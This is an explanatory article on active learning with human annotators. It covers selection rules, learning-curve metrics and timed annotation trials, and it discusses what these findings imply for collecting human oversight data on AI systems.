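# Active learning with human annotators: the learning-curve evidence and how human oversight data should be collected

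## What is active learning, and how is its saving measured?

Active learning is a way of training a machine-learning model that uses the model's current predictions to choose which examples people label next. Most such models learn from labelled examples, such as emails marked as spam or recordings transcribed by a linguist. Raw examples are often plentiful, but labelling them is slow. Settles's *Active Learning Literature Survey* (2010) cites estimates that transcribing one minute of speech word by word takes about ten minutes, and marking its individual sounds takes nearly seven hours. Finding the entities and relations in a simple news story can take half an hour or more. Some labels improve a model very little because they repeat information from earlier labels. Active learning is meant to avoid these, so that the model reaches a given accuracy with less work by annotators (the people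 who label, correct, compare or rate examples). Researchers measure the saving against random sampling, in which examples are chosen by chance.

People who rate a chatbot's answers or review an AI agent's actions are also annotators with limited hours, so active learning methods developed for spam filters and news text may apply to supervising AI. How far they apply depends a good deal on what "less work" means, and researchers have mostly counted labels rather than time.

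### The loop

Most applications start from a pool, a collection of unlabelled examples gathered in advance. Examples can also arrive one at a time, with a rule that determines immediately whether each is worth labelling. A third option is for the program to generate its own examples, but this has worked badly with human annotators. Settles recounts a 1992 experiment by Lang and Baum in which a neural network generated images of handwritten characters for people to identify, and many of the images were hybrids that resembled no character.

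With a pool, the procedure runs in rounds. McEwen, Zhang and Stowell (2026), in *Active Learning for Biodiversity Monitoring*, set out the stages for ecologists, and they are much the same in any field:

1. Annotators label a seed set, usually a small random draw from the pool.
2. The developers train a first model on the seed set.
3. That model runs over everything left in the pool and returns, for each example, a probability for each possible label.
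4. A selection rule turns the probabilities into a score, ranks the examples and picks the next batch.
5. Annotators label the batch.
6. The developers add the new labels to the old ones and retrain.
7. Steps 3 to 6 repeat until the budget runs out, the planned number of rounds is over, or the model reaches a target accuracy.

Several of these steps require extra computation or labelling. Picking one example at a time would make the most of each label, but the model would have to be retrained after every answer, so batches of 20 to 100 are common in wildlife monitoring. A rule that scores every example separately can waste labels by filling a batch with near-copies of the same puzzling photograph. Stopping at a target accuracy requires a separate set of labelled examples to measure accuracy, and annotators have to label those as well. In Settles's experience, money or some other outside constraint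 ends a project, probably well before any automatic stopping rule would.

### A test task: named entities

Many of the experiments with live annotators concern named entity recognition, a basic task of information extraction. The job is to mark the names of people, places, drugs and the like in running text. Tjong Kim Sang and De Meulder, in *Introduction to the CoNLL-2003 Shared Task*, give this example from a widely used news corpus:

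> [ORG U.N.] official [PER Ekeus] heads for [LOC Baghdad].

The sentence contains an organisation, a person and a location, and the other words carry no tag. A program's marking counts as right only if it matches the true entity exactly. Suppose a program gets Ekeus and Baghdad right but marks "U.N. official" as the organisation. Two of its three marked items are right, so its precision (the share of marked items that are right) is 2/3. It has found two of the three true entities, so its recall (the share of true items found) is also 2/3. The F-measure is the harmonic mean of the two:

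$$F = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

The F-measure here is 0.67. If the program had marked only the other two names and not the organisation, its precision would have been 1, its recall still 2/3, and its F-measure 0.80. The harmonic mean is closer to the lower of precision and recall, so a program cannot score well by marking nearly everything or nearly nothing.

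Shen, Yun and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Active Learning for Named Entity Recognition*, ran the loop on this task with a neural network. They started with 1% of an English training corpus of about 1.1 million words, and in each round the selection rule picked sentences totalling another 20,000 words. With 24.9% of the corpus, the network reached 99% of the F-measure of the best model trained on all of it. Nobody labelled anything during the experiment, because the corpus was already labelled and the program revealed each sentence's labels when the rule picked it.

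### Which examples to pick

The most common selection rule is uncertainty sampling, which picks the examples whose labels the current model is least sure of. Settles gives three ways to measure this uncertainty. In these measures, $P(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model assigns to label $y$ on example $x$, and $\hat{y}_1$ and $\hat{y}_2$ are the most probable and second most probable labels.

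- Least confidence: $1 - P(\hat{y}_1 \mid x)$. Pick the examples with the highest value.
- Margin: $P(\hat{y}_1 \mid x) - P(\hat{y}_2 \mid x)$. Pick the lowest.
- Entropy: $-\sum_y P(y \mid x) \log P(y \mid x)$. Pick the highest.

With only two possible labels, all three pick the example whose probability is nearest to one half. With more labels they can disagree. The word "Madison" may be a president, a city in Wisconsin or a sports team, and a half-trained model might assign these probabilities to it in two different sentences:

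| | Person | Location | Organisation | Least confidence | Margin | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence A | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 1.23 |
| Sentence B | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.15 | 1.54 |

Least confidence and entropy both select sentence B for annotation, because the model spreads its probability across all three labels. Margin selects sentence A, where the model nearly rules out one label but gives the other two similar probabilities. Settles suggests margin or least confidence for reducing wrong labels and entropy for improving the probabilities, but adds that direct comparisons have had mixed results.

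For named entity tagging, active learning normally selects whole sentences to label. Least confidence then selects the sentences whose most probable tag sequence has the lowest probability. This probability is a product over the words, so it tends to be lower for longer sentences. If every word has a probability of 0.98, a ten-word sentence has a probability of 0.82 and a forty-word sentence 0.45. Shen and colleagues noticed that this rule tended to select long sentences, which take more work to label, and switched to the average log-probability per word.

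Query by committee uses several models trained on the same labels and picks the examples on which their predictions disagree most.

### Why selection can save labels, and what one wrong answer does

A toy problem from active learning theory shows how large the saving could be. Suppose 1,000 points lie in a row, labeled 0 up to some unknown place and 1 after it, and the task is to find that place. There are 1,001 possibilities. Labeling the middle point rules out about half of them, and labeling the middle of what remains rules out about half again. Since $2^{10} = 1{,}024$, ten labels are enough to find the place and infer the other 990 labels.

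Random labels narrow the range far more slowly. If every place is equally likely, ten random labels leave 166 possibilities on average and a hundred leave about 19. It takes about 667 random labels before annotators have labelled the two points on either side of the change. In general, pushing the error rate below $\varepsilon$ in this problem takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon$ random labels but only about $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ chosen ones. Real tasks seldom allow so large a saving. Settles cites Dasgupta's result that, for linear classifiers, selection brings no improvement of this kind in the worst case.

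The search also relies on every answer being right. Suppose the change comes after point 700, and the annotator, who labels point 500 first, wrongly answers 1. The search then discards everything from 500 upward. Every later answer is correctly 0, so the search places the change just before point 500. The resulting model gets the 201 points from 500 to 700 wrong, and none of the later answers contradicts the mistake. If the same mistake occurred among 100 random labels, about twenty correct labels between 500 and 700 would contradict it, and the threshold that best fits all the labels would stay near 700.

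An annotator who is right 95% of the time gives ten correct answers in a row only about 60% of the time. Mistakes are also not spread evenly across examples. Uncertainty sampling selects borderline cases, and McEwen and colleagues point out that these are often the ambiguous ones that experts find hardest to label. A mistake does less harm under practical rules than in binary search, because the model is fitted to all the labels together. Annotators can also label a doubtful example twice, but the second label costs about as much as the first, which reduces the saving.

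### Reading a learning curve

A learning curve plots a model's performance against the amount of labelling done so far. Experimenters usually draw one curve for active learning and another for random sampling, and compare the two.

One way to compare learning curves is vertically, by checking which model is better at the same cost. Settles gives a simulation in which a classifier had to tell newsgroup posts about baseball from posts about hockey. After 30 labels, uncertainty sampling had reached 81% accuracy and random sampling 73%.

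The other comparison is horizontal, and measures how many labels each method needs to reach the same performance. Clancy, Bayer and Kozierok (2012) illustrate it with images of handwritten digits in *Active Learning with a Human In The Loop*, a technical report from the American research organisation MITRE. In each round they added to the training set the 20 images on which the previous model was least confident, and in a parallel run they added 20 images at random. Reaching 96% accuracy on a separate test set took 2,020 chosen labels or 4,020 random ones, a saving of 2,000 labels, or just under half. This too was a simulation, on a dataset that was already labelled.

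Anyone who pays annotators will want the horizontal reading, because it gives the saving in labels, which are what they pay for. *Smooth Sailing*, a 2022 study of language models, reports this saving as the number of extra labels that random selection needs to catch up. Most studies do not. Kath, Gouvêa and Sonntag (2026), in *The Speed-up Factor*, reviewed 306 papers from 2017 to 2024 that tested selection methods. Of these, 271 plotted learning curves and 169 compared performance at a fixed budget, but only 26 compared budgets at a fixed performance.

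Both readings depend on where along the curves they are taken. The two curves start together at the seed set and meet again once annotators have labelled the whole pool, so a vertical gap that is wide at 30 labels may be gone by the end. The horizontal saving depends on the target and on the pool. McEwen and colleagues found seven wildlife studies that had a random baseline and reported a reduction in labels. The mean reduction was 64% and the maximum was 89%. They are wary of such figures. Camera-trap archives contain many near-identical frames, so a small share of the labels may be enough even if they are picked at random, and a reported reduction above 99% can come as much from this repetition as from the selection rule.

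To avoid choosing a single point, many researchers report the area under the whole curve. Let $p_0, \dots, p_k$ be the performance at costs $n_0, \dots, n_k$. Joining the points with straight lines and dividing by the range of costs gives

$$A = \frac{1}{n_k - n_0} \sum_{i=1}^{k} (n_i - n_{i-1}) \, \frac{p_{i-1} + p_i}{2}$$

The division turns the area into an average performance. *nnActive* (2025), a framework for testing active learning on 3D medical scans, uses this kind of score. A curve that stays flat at 0.8 gets a score of 0.8.

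A weakness of the area score is that a long plateau dilutes an early advantage. In an invented example, active learning raises the F-measure from 0.50 at 100 labels to 0.70 at 200 and 0.75 at 300, while random sampling raises it from 0.50 to 0.60 to 0.70. The area scores are 0.66 and 0.60. If the experiment continues to 1,400 labels, with both curves flat at 0.80 from 400 labels onward, the scores become 0.78 and 0.77, even though the early advantage is unchanged.

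Kath and colleagues found this sensitivity to the stopping point in their own simulations. Their alternative is the speed-up factor, the fraction of random sampling's labels that the selection rule needs for the same performance. They estimate it by fitting a smooth curve to each set of results. For the digits, the raw fraction at 96% accuracy is 2,020/4,020, or 0.50. A value above 1 means that random sampling needed fewer labels, as happened with an uncertainty rule in one of their image experiments. The ratio is useful only if it stays roughly constant along the curve, which it did in their tests except where performance remained low throughout.

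An area score also depends on the scale of the horizontal axis. *Active Learning and Experimental Design with SVMs* (Ho, Tsai and Lin, 2011) describes a competition that plotted the number of labels on a logarithmic scale, so that going from 10 labels to 20 counted as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000. Contestants began with one labelled example. On the six practice datasets, Ho and colleagues found that selecting the points nearest the model's decision boundary scored lower than random selection on four, the same on one and higher on one. Giving the first few labels so much weight disadvantages a rule that selects points using a model trained on very few examples.

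### Simulations and timed trials

All the results so far come from simulations, which replay labels already in a corpus without a human annotator. Simulations are easy to repeat. Clancy and colleagues ran each of their selection rules for named entities 100 times from different random seed sentences, to see how much the learning curve varied by chance. But in a simulation every answer arrives immediately, agrees with the corpus and costs the same, so, as McEwen and colleagues observe, the results largely leave out the cost of annotation. This is still normal practice. *BioDCASE* (2026), a challenge on recognising animal sounds, ranks its entries by the area under the learning curve, without counting annotation cost.

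A timed trial measures how long people take to label examples live. Difficult examples take longer than easy ones, and annotators get tired, make slips and sometimes wait while the model retrains, any of which can change the measured saving. If a random digit took one second to label and a chosen one took two, reaching 96% accuracy would take 4,020 seconds with random digits and 4,040 with chosen ones, so halving the number of labels would save no time. The MITRE group later timed annotators, with much less encouraging results than the digit curve. Timed trials are expensive, so they tend to involve few people, and an annotator cannot come fresh to a text they have already labelled.

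The distinction is important for human oversight data. These data are the labels, comparisons and reviews that people give on an AI system's behaviour, which developers or outside examiners use to train or check the system. For example, a rater might pick the better of two chatbot replies, or an engineer might read an AI agent's record of its actions and flag an unsafe step. Some of these judgements take seconds and others take hours, and two careful reviewers may disagree on the harder ones, so the number of labels is a poor measure of the work behind them.

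The same hours have to cover both training and checking. McEwen and colleagues write the expert budget in ecology as $B = B_{\text{train}} + B_{\text{val}}$, where the first part covers labels that improve the model and the second covers labels that measure its performance. Labels from uncertainty sampling work well for training but poorly for evaluation, because they come from the cases that are hardest for the model and make its error rate look worse than it is. People who supervise an AI system must likewise divide their time between correcting it and measuring how often it fails.

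## Why does a saving in sentences not mean a saving in hours?

Active learning reduces the number of sentences people label, but the sentences it picks usually take longer to label. Suppose a named entity tagger reaches its target F-measure after 600 random sentences or 300 chosen ones. At 11 seconds each, the random sentences take 110 minutes to label. At 25 seconds each, the chosen sentences take 125 minutes, or 14% longer. In this invented example, active learning would save time only if the chosen sentences took less than 22 seconds each.

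The 25 seconds could come from longer sentences, from slower work on each word, or from both. Let $N$ be the number of sentences, $L$ the average number of words in a sentence and $t$ the average time per word, with the subscript $a$ for active learning and $r$ for random sampling. The ratio of the total times $H$ is then

$$\frac{H_a}{H_r} = \frac{N_a}{N_r} \times \frac{L_a}{L_r} \times \frac{t_a}{t_r}$$

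Suppose a model learns as much from 300 chosen sentences as from 600 random ones. If the random sentences average 22 words and take 0.5 seconds a word to annotate, while the chosen ones average 40 words and take 0.625 seconds a word, the chosen set takes 14% longer in total (0.50 × 1.82 × 1.25 = 1.14). A learning curve plotted against sentences includes only the first factor, so it would show a saving of 50%. A curve plotted against tokens (the words and punctuation marks that a program treats as separate units) also includes the difference in sentence length. Counting words only, it would show a saving of 9%, from 13,200 to 12,000. Only a curve plotted against measured time would include all three factors and show the 14% increase.

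*A Survey of Active Learning for Natural Language Processing* (2022) found that most work assumes every example takes the same effort to annotate, and that many other studies measure effort by counting tokens. The survey says that actual annotation time is probably the best measure.

### Why uncertain sentences take longer

One reason is that active learning tends to select longer sentences. Tomanek and Hahn (2010), in *A Comparison of Models for Cost-Sensitive Active Learning*, found this for least confidence, as did Shen and colleagues. Clancy and colleagues at MITRE found that six of the seven selection rules they tested favoured longer sentences. They did not investigate why, but thought it likely that the model gives a very low probability to a sentence with several names, because each name is a chance for a mistake.

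Researchers disagree about whether a selection rule should correct for length. Token entropy, the one exception among the seven, averages the model's uncertainty over the words of a sentence. Settles and Craven (2008), in *An Analysis of Active Learning Strategies for Sequence Labeling Tasks*, proposed multiplying that average by the number of words, so that a forty-word sentence scores four times as high as a ten-word sentence with the same average. They argued that a rule should not discourage long sentences if these contain more information. This makes sense if annotators charge by the sentence, but if they charge by the hour, a sentence with four times the information that takes four times as long to annotate is no better value.

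Averaging over words, as Shen and colleagues also did, accounts for sentence length but not difficulty. *Investigating the Effects of Selective Sampling on the Annotation Task* (Hachey, Alex and Becker, 2005) measured difficulty directly. Two astrophysics PhD students each labelled the same 1,000 random sentences from abstracts of radio astronomy papers, marking instruments, celestial objects, types of object and spectral features. After the labelling was finished, the researchers ranked the sentences by how strongly two models disagreed about them, so the ranking could not have influenced the students.

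The students agreed with each other less on sentences the models disagreed on, and generally spent more time per token on them. Nearly all the students' disagreements were about where an entity begins or ends. For example, one might mark "broad emission lines" and the other only "emission lines". The 100 sentences with the highest average disagreement between the models also had a different mix of entities. Instrument names, the rarest type, rose from 9.7% of one student's agreed labels in the full set to 12.4% in these sentences, while the most common type fell from 43.7% to 31.7%.

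The link with time was weak, though. The correlation between the models' average disagreement on a sentence and the time per token was 0.16, or 0.22 without the sentences in which both students found no entities. For the largest disagreement on any single word, the correlation was about zero. Much of the variation in time therefore had other causes. Despite the extra difficulty, selection still saved tokens. When the same students labelled chosen sentences live, the tagger reached an F-measure of 0.76 with 38.5% fewer tokens.

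Examples that a model is uncertain about can take longer to label even when length is not a factor. Herde, Huseljic and colleagues (2024), in *dopanim*, recorded how long 20 people took to identify animals in photographs, using 15 classes in four groups of lookalikes. They then ran a simulation in which a pretrained vision model picked 100 images per round. Uncertainty sampling gave higher accuracy than random sampling for the same number of images, but people had spent an average of almost a second longer on each image it selected.

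### From sentences to tokens

Clancy and colleagues compared these units because they were adding features to MITRE's annotation toolkit, and active learning was an obvious candidate. They first reproduced Settles and Craven's simulations on three labelled collections, two of news text and one for removing personal details from medical records. The tagger was a conditional random field, a statistical model that scores the tags of a whole sentence together, so each word's tag depends on the tags of its neighbours.

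The MITRE group started each run with five random seed sentences and added five chosen ones per round. It continued for 500 rounds, up to 2,500 sentences, whereas Settles and Craven had stopped at 150. It did 100 runs for each selection rule and 100 random baselines, whose results varied widely. Batches of 20 sentences gave the same curves as batches of five.

Active learning had a consistently large lead when the group plotted results against the number of sentences. The lead shrank when they plotted the same runs against tokens, because 2,500 chosen sentences contained more tokens than 2,500 random ones. Least confidence and random sampling were indistinguishable at first, and least confidence moved ahead only after several thousand tokens, so a project that annotated no more than that would have gained nothing from it.

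When the researchers selected whole documents, active selection did no better per token than random selection. Selecting random sentences did better than both. Their explanation was that sentences from many documents are more varied than consecutive sentences from one. If token counts were a good guide to annotation time, a project could save time by labelling random sentences from many documents instead of whole documents, without needing a selection rule or waiting for a model to retrain.

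### Eight people and a clock

To test this, the group timed eight MITRE colleagues, who ranged from expert annotators to complete beginners. Each spent 35 minutes annotating whole documents and 35 minutes annotating segment by segment, and half started with each mode. In segment mode, the program highlighted one segment within its document and moved to the next when the annotator marked it complete. In both modes, people corrected labels suggested by a tagger that had been trained on 15 documents and had an F-measure of 0.47. The researchers then trained new models on each person's labels and compared the two modes after equal amounts of annotation time.

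In the report's curves for one annotator, segment mode looks better per token but not per minute. Across all eight people, document mode was slightly more efficient. This matters for active learning because a rule that selects individual sentences forces people to work in something like segment mode. A likely reason for the difference is that a reader who starts in the middle of an article may have to look around for context to tell whether "Madison" is a person or a city. Boredom is an unlikely reason, since all eight said they preferred segment mode.

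The advantage of document mode was statistically significant at the 0.05 level on a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which compares paired measurements. The researchers warned against reading too much into this, because the test assumes independent pairs, and a model trained on 1,500 seconds of someone's work has also been trained on the labels from the first 1,000 seconds. The measurements in the two modes also came at different moments, so the researchers matched them by interpolation. Interpolating the other way round would have produced many more pairs from the same eight people and a much lower p-value. They concluded that the significance might be an artefact, but that the experiment still contradicted the idea that segment mode saves time.

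The experiment compared two ways of presenting text, and nobody in it labelled text that active learning had selected. It therefore gives no direct evidence of how long people would take to label sentences that a model is uncertain about.

### From tokens to edits

The experiment recorded in detail what people did and how long it took. Times varied greatly, and the same segments did not always slow everyone down. Some of the delays may have had little to do with the text. One participant reported that stray mouse clicks could create or change labels, and that fixing these errors could take longer than labelling from scratch.

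The researchers tried to predict the time each segment would take from its length, its suggested labels and the corrections people made. The predictions had a correlation of 0.75 with the actual times, leaving over 40% of the variation unexplained. Even that figure is optimistic, because some of the inputs, such as the number of corrections, are known only after someone has done the work. The researchers did not build a selection rule from these predictions because, by their reading, an earlier study by Settles, Craven and Friedland had reached a correlation of 0.85 and still saved no time.

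In this analysis, the number of edits a person made predicted annotation time better than the number of tokens did, and the number of tokens predicted it better than assuming that every sentence took the same time. This finding changed the researchers' view of active learning, so they plotted their simulations a third time, against the number of edits needed to correct the tagger's suggested labels. An edit could move an entity's boundary, change its type, delete it or add a missing one.

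| Cost scale | Least confidence | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences | Large lead over random | Large lead over random |
| Tokens | Level at first, then a smaller lead | Smaller lead |
| Edits | Worse than random | Same as random |

The reversal makes sense because least confidence selects sentences in which the tagger's suggestions are probably wrong, and every wrong suggestion needs an edit. Random sampling includes many sentences that the tagger already gets right, which add to the training data without adding to the number of edits.

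Sentences that need no correction still take up the annotator's time, because the annotator has to read them before deciding to leave them alone. *From Human Corrections to Learned Segmentations* (Sporring, 2026), a review of how people correct computer-drawn outlines in images, describes an experiment by Benenson and colleagues in which people could make up to four corrective clicks per round. Rounds with no clicks still took about four seconds, and rounds with four clicks were faster than rounds with three. Someone who reads through an AI agent's log and finds nothing wrong has likewise spent time without making any edits.

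Leaving out reading time can reverse a comparison between active learning and random selection. Suppose 100 random sentences need 50 edits in total, and 50 sentences chosen by active learning need 60 and train an equally good tagger. Each edit takes 3 seconds. Reading takes 4 seconds for a random sentence and 6 for a chosen one, because chosen sentences are longer. Active learning then needs 20% more edits but takes 480 seconds instead of 550, a saving of 13%. Counting only edits is therefore biased against active learning, much as counting sentences is biased in its favour. The MITRE data cannot show how large the bias was, because the simulations counted the edits that a sentence needed, while the time predictions used the edits that people actually made. The researchers realised only after the experiment that they could not compare the number of edits needed with measured annotation times.

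### MITRE's decision

Clancy and colleagues left active learning out of the toolkit and said they could not recommend the tested form to MITRE's sponsors. It may have done worse than random sampling, and it would have required annotators to work sentence by sentence and to wait while the program retrained the model and tagged and ranked the text again.

This was a reasonable decision for a toolkit in 2012, and the group noted that other tasks, models, selection rules or interfaces might give a different result. Their sessions were too short to show the effects of fatigue, and all began at the same point on the learning curve, when the tagger was poor and easy to improve. The simulations used conditional random fields, which neural networks have since largely replaced for this task.

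### The same question in recorded seconds

The MITRE report wrongly states that no published work had suggested active learning could reduce annotation time for this kind of task. Two years earlier, Tomanek and Hahn's *Annotation Time Stamps* had reported a simulation that did suggest this, and it measured annotation effort by recorded labelling times. MITRE's reference list does not include the paper.

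Tomanek and Hahn had two linguistics students mark people, places and organisations in 3,113 sentences from news reports of plane crashes, and recorded how long each sentence took. They then ran active learning on the labelled sentences, using least confidence to select sentences and a conditional random field as the model, much as MITRE did later. They measured the effort for each sentence by the time one of the students had spent on it. They averaged the results over 20 runs, each starting from 20 random sentences.

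| Cost of reaching an F-measure of 0.89 | Random sampling | Active learning | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 60,015 | 32,513 | 46% |
| Seconds | About 13,000 | 8,728 | 33% |

Dividing seconds by tokens gives about 0.22 seconds per token for random sentences and 0.27 for chosen ones. The chosen text thus took about 24% longer to label per token, which reduced the saving but left most of it. Labeling time varied far more from sentence to sentence than these averages suggest. In their other 2010 paper, Tomanek and Hahn report that three quarters of the sentences took 7.5 seconds or less, while nearly a tenth took more than 15. A selection rule that often picks from that slowest tenth can quickly lose the time it saves elsewhere.

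These students started from unlabelled text, so they spent time even on sentences that a tagger would have got right and on sentences with no names. That may largely explain why least confidence saved time here but looked worse than random when MITRE counted edits. Evidence from a correction task points the same way. Haertel, Ringger and colleagues (2008), in *Assessing the Costs of Sampling Methods in Active Learning for Annotation*, studied part-of-speech tagging, which marks words as nouns, verbs and so on. They estimated labelling time with a formula that included both sentence length and the number of corrections, fitted to the times of people correcting suggested tags. By this measure, active learning needed 77% fewer hours than random sampling to reach 96.5% accuracy. The best selection method depended on how they measured annotation effort.

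The 33% saving is more direct evidence than the 77%, because it uses the recorded time for each sentence instead of a formula. But the conditions favoured active learning. The students labelled every sentence in shuffled order, one at a time, so random sampling could not benefit from the context that may have helped MITRE's annotators in document mode. They used keyboard shortcuts in a quiet room, in sessions short enough to avoid fatigue. Because they had finished labelling before the simulation began, they never had to wait for a model to retrain or work through a long run of the sentences that were hardest for it to label.

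## What happened when annotators worked against the clock?

Active learning helped some annotators and not others in the two most detailed timed trials with text. Chen, Lask and colleagues (2017), in *An active learning-enabled annotation system for clinical named entity recognition*, had two nurses label sentences from hospital notes, spending two hours on random sentences and two hours on sentences chosen by active learning. The chosen sentences produced the better model for one nurse and the worse model for the other. Baldridge and Palmer (2009), in *How well does active learning actually work?*, found that uncertainty sampling helped both of their annotators, but for one of them the benefit turned into a loss when the program also suggested labels.

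Both trials, unlike MITRE's experiment, measured labelling time on the sentences that active learning actually selects, because the model chose examples while people were labelling.

### Two nurses

The nurses marked medical problems, treatments and lab tests in sentences from clinical notes. Chen and colleagues wanted to stop uncertainty sampling from filling a batch with nearly identical sentences, such as prescriptions that differ only in drug and dose.

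Their selection rule, CAUSE (Clustering And Uncertainty Sampling Engine), groups the sentences by subject before any labelling begins. A topic model, which finds words that tend to occur in the same documents, describes each sentence as a mixture of topics, and a clustering program puts sentences with similar mixtures together. During labelling, CAUSE repeats three steps:

1. Score every unlabelled sentence by least confidence.
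2. Average the scores within each cluster and rank the clusters by this average.
3. Take the most uncertain sentence from each of the top five clusters.

Each batch therefore contains five sentences on different subjects. Labelling one sentence is meant to help the model with the rest of its cluster. Once the model has learned that a word followed by a dose is a treatment, it may recognise other drugs in the same position.

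Chen and colleagues first ran a simulation on a labelled corpus. Each method selected about 7,200 words, which the researchers assumed would take two hours to annotate at one word per second. CAUSE reached an F-measure of 0.713, compared with 0.697 for least confidence alone and 0.696 for random sampling. Over the whole learning curve, least confidence alone did worse than random sampling. CAUSE outperformed both most of the time, so the researchers used it in the live trial.

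The nurses trained by studying the guidelines, comparing their labels with the corpus sentence by sentence, and practising for nearly three hours. They then labelled random sentences for four half-hour sessions in one week and sentences selected by CAUSE for four sessions in the next. The program retrained the model in the background while the nurses kept labelling from the previous ranking, so they never had to wait.

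| Two hours of labelling | Nurse 1, random | Nurse 1, CAUSE | Nurse 2, random | Nurse 2, CAUSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final F-measure of the model | 0.680 | 0.666 | 0.682 | 0.691 |
| Sentences labelled | 655 | 232 | 651 | 240 |
| Words in those sentences | 8,023 | 6,333 | 7,325 | 6,455 |
| Entities marked | 945 | 926 | 882 | 948 |
| Words per minute | 67.7 | 53.3 | 62.4 | 54.3 |

Random sampling beat CAUSE by 0.014 for nurse 1, and CAUSE beat random sampling by 0.009 for nurse 2. For each nurse, the winning method also had the larger area under the learning curve. These differences are small and come from single runs. MITRE's random baselines varied widely over 100 runs, so either result could be chance.

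Another problem is that both nurses used random sampling in the first week and CAUSE in the second, so any improvement with practice would have favoured CAUSE. Nurse 2 marked entities about 7% faster in the second week, while nurse 1 was 2% slower. For each nurse, the better model came from the week in which they marked more entities. Two nurses are too few to prove much, but a change in working speed could explain the split result just as well as a difference between the selection rules.

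The trial does show why the simulation was too optimistic. The simulation gave every method the same number of words, but in two hours nurse 1 labelled 21% fewer words with CAUSE than with random sampling, and nurse 2 labelled 12% fewer. Human mistakes probably lowered the results too. Nurse 1 labelled 8,023 random words and the resulting model reached 0.680, while 7,200 random words with the corpus's own labels had given 0.696. The nurses' labels had F-measures between 0.81 and 0.83 when scored against the corpus.

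### The break-even point

The nurses labelled about 5.5 random sentences a minute but only about 2.0 chosen ones. Let $v_r$ be the average improvement in the model from a random sentence and $v_a$ the average improvement from a chosen one. The two methods do equally well in the same time when

$$5.5 \, v_r = 2.0 \, v_a, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{v_a}{v_r} = \frac{5.5}{2.0} \approx 2.8$$

Active learning therefore had to reach the same F-measure as random selection with about 36% as many sentences.

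The two methods performed nearly equally well, so CAUSE must have come close to this mark. On average, each sentence it chose helped the model almost three times as much as a random one but took almost three times as long to label.

Most of the extra time came from sentence length. For nurse 1, the chosen sentences were 2.2 times as long as the random ones, and each word took 1.27 times as long to annotate. For nurse 2, the factors were 2.4 and 1.15. CAUSE ranks sentences by least confidence, which favours long sentences, and the clustering does not correct for this.

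Labelling time also closely followed the number of entities. Both nurses marked between 7.3 and 7.9 entities a minute with either method, and a chosen sentence contained about four entities, compared with about 1.4 in a random one. Drawing boxes around objects in photographs similarly takes longer when an image contains more objects. In *Enhancing Active Learning Performance with Initial Data Selection Based on Foundation Models* (2026), each box took four seconds on average, plus one second to move to the next image. At that rate, an image with one object takes five seconds and an image with six takes 25.

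Chen and colleagues concluded that a selection rule should account for labelling time. *Active Learning for Named Entity Recognition in Clinical Text* (2015), a dissertation on the same kind of system, describes a rule that does.

### Two linguists and a Mayan language

Baldridge and Palmer's annotators were linguists working on Uspanteko, a Mayan language. Linguists who document a language divide each word into morphemes, its smallest meaningful parts, and label each one with its meaning or grammatical function. For example, *inyolj* ("my language") consists of *in-* (my), *yol* (language) and the ending *-j*. The texts were already divided into morphemes, and the annotators chose labels from a set of about 70. Saving annotators' time matters because few people have the training for this work and languages are dying out faster than linguists can record them.

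One annotator, the expert, was a native speaker of a closely related language and had worked on Uspanteko extensively. The other was an experienced field linguist who had never worked on Uspanteko and relied on a dictionary. Each labelled clauses under six conditions. The clauses were selected in text order, at random or by uncertainty sampling, each with and without label suggestions. When the program made suggestions, it showed the model's most probable label and a ranked list of the serious alternatives. Without suggestions, the annotator saw only the labels previously given to the same morpheme, the most frequent first.

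People get faster with practice, so, as Baldridge and Palmer point out, the same clause takes longer to annotate early in a project than it would later. A replay of recorded times cannot reproduce this effect. Baldridge and Palmer rotated the conditions so that each round had ten clauses from each condition, which spread the effects of practice much more evenly than the nurses' schedule did. Both annotators completed 56 rounds, or 560 clauses per condition. Baldridge and Palmer timed every clause, an approach they took from an earlier live experiment by Ngai and Yarowsky.

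Because all the conditions drew on the same pool, rotating annotators through them meant that annotators saw some clauses more than once. For each annotator, the two uncertainty conditions shared well over half their clauses. An annotator may well be faster the second time they see a clause, which could have made uncertainty sampling look somewhat better than it was.

#### Reading the results

To compare the conditions, Baldridge and Palmer fitted a smooth curve to the model's accuracy over time:

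$$f(c) = \frac{V (A + c)}{K + c}$$

Here $c$ is the time spent so far, $V$ is the accuracy that the curve approaches in the long run, and $K$ and $A$ control its shape. The area score of this curve is the average accuracy $\bar{f}$ over the period. If accuracy is a percentage, the overall percentage error reduction of condition X over condition Y is

$$\text{OPER}(X, Y) = 100 \times \frac{\bar{f}_X - \bar{f}_Y}{100 - \bar{f}_Y}$$

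Suppose the model averages 50% accuracy in one condition and 57% in another. The average error falls from 50% to 43%, a relative reduction of 14%. This is a vertical comparison of the learning curves, so it does not mean that the annotator needed 14% less time.

The comparison covers the first 12,500 seconds of labelling, the shortest time either annotator spent in any condition. The paper's figure of about 35 hours for this period is wrong, since 12,500 seconds is about 3.5 hours.

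Linguists usually label a text from beginning to end without a program's help. The table gives the error reduction compared with working that way.

| Condition | Expert | Non-expert |
|---|---|---|
| Random, no suggestions | 8.9% | 13.5% |
| Uncertainty, no suggestions | 14.2% | 19.2% |
| Text order, suggestions | 6.3% | 10.2% |
| Random, suggestions | 10.5% | 18.6% |
| Uncertainty, suggestions | 14.5% | 11.2% |

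Random sampling, which needs no model, gave more than half the benefit of unaided uncertainty sampling. This fits MITRE's result for random sentences from many documents.

Without suggestions, uncertainty sampling reduced the expert's average error by 5.8% and the non-expert's by 6.6% compared with random sampling. With suggestions, the expert's error was still 4.5% lower, but the non-expert's was 9.1% higher, so he would have done better with randomly chosen clauses and no help from the model.

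The paper's abstract says that the non-expert did best with random selection and suggestions, but the paper reports a slightly better result for him with uncertainty sampling and no suggestions (19.2% against 18.6%). With only one person per level of expertise, a gap that small doesn't show that either method was better for him. The large drop when he combined uncertainty sampling with suggestions is harder to dismiss.

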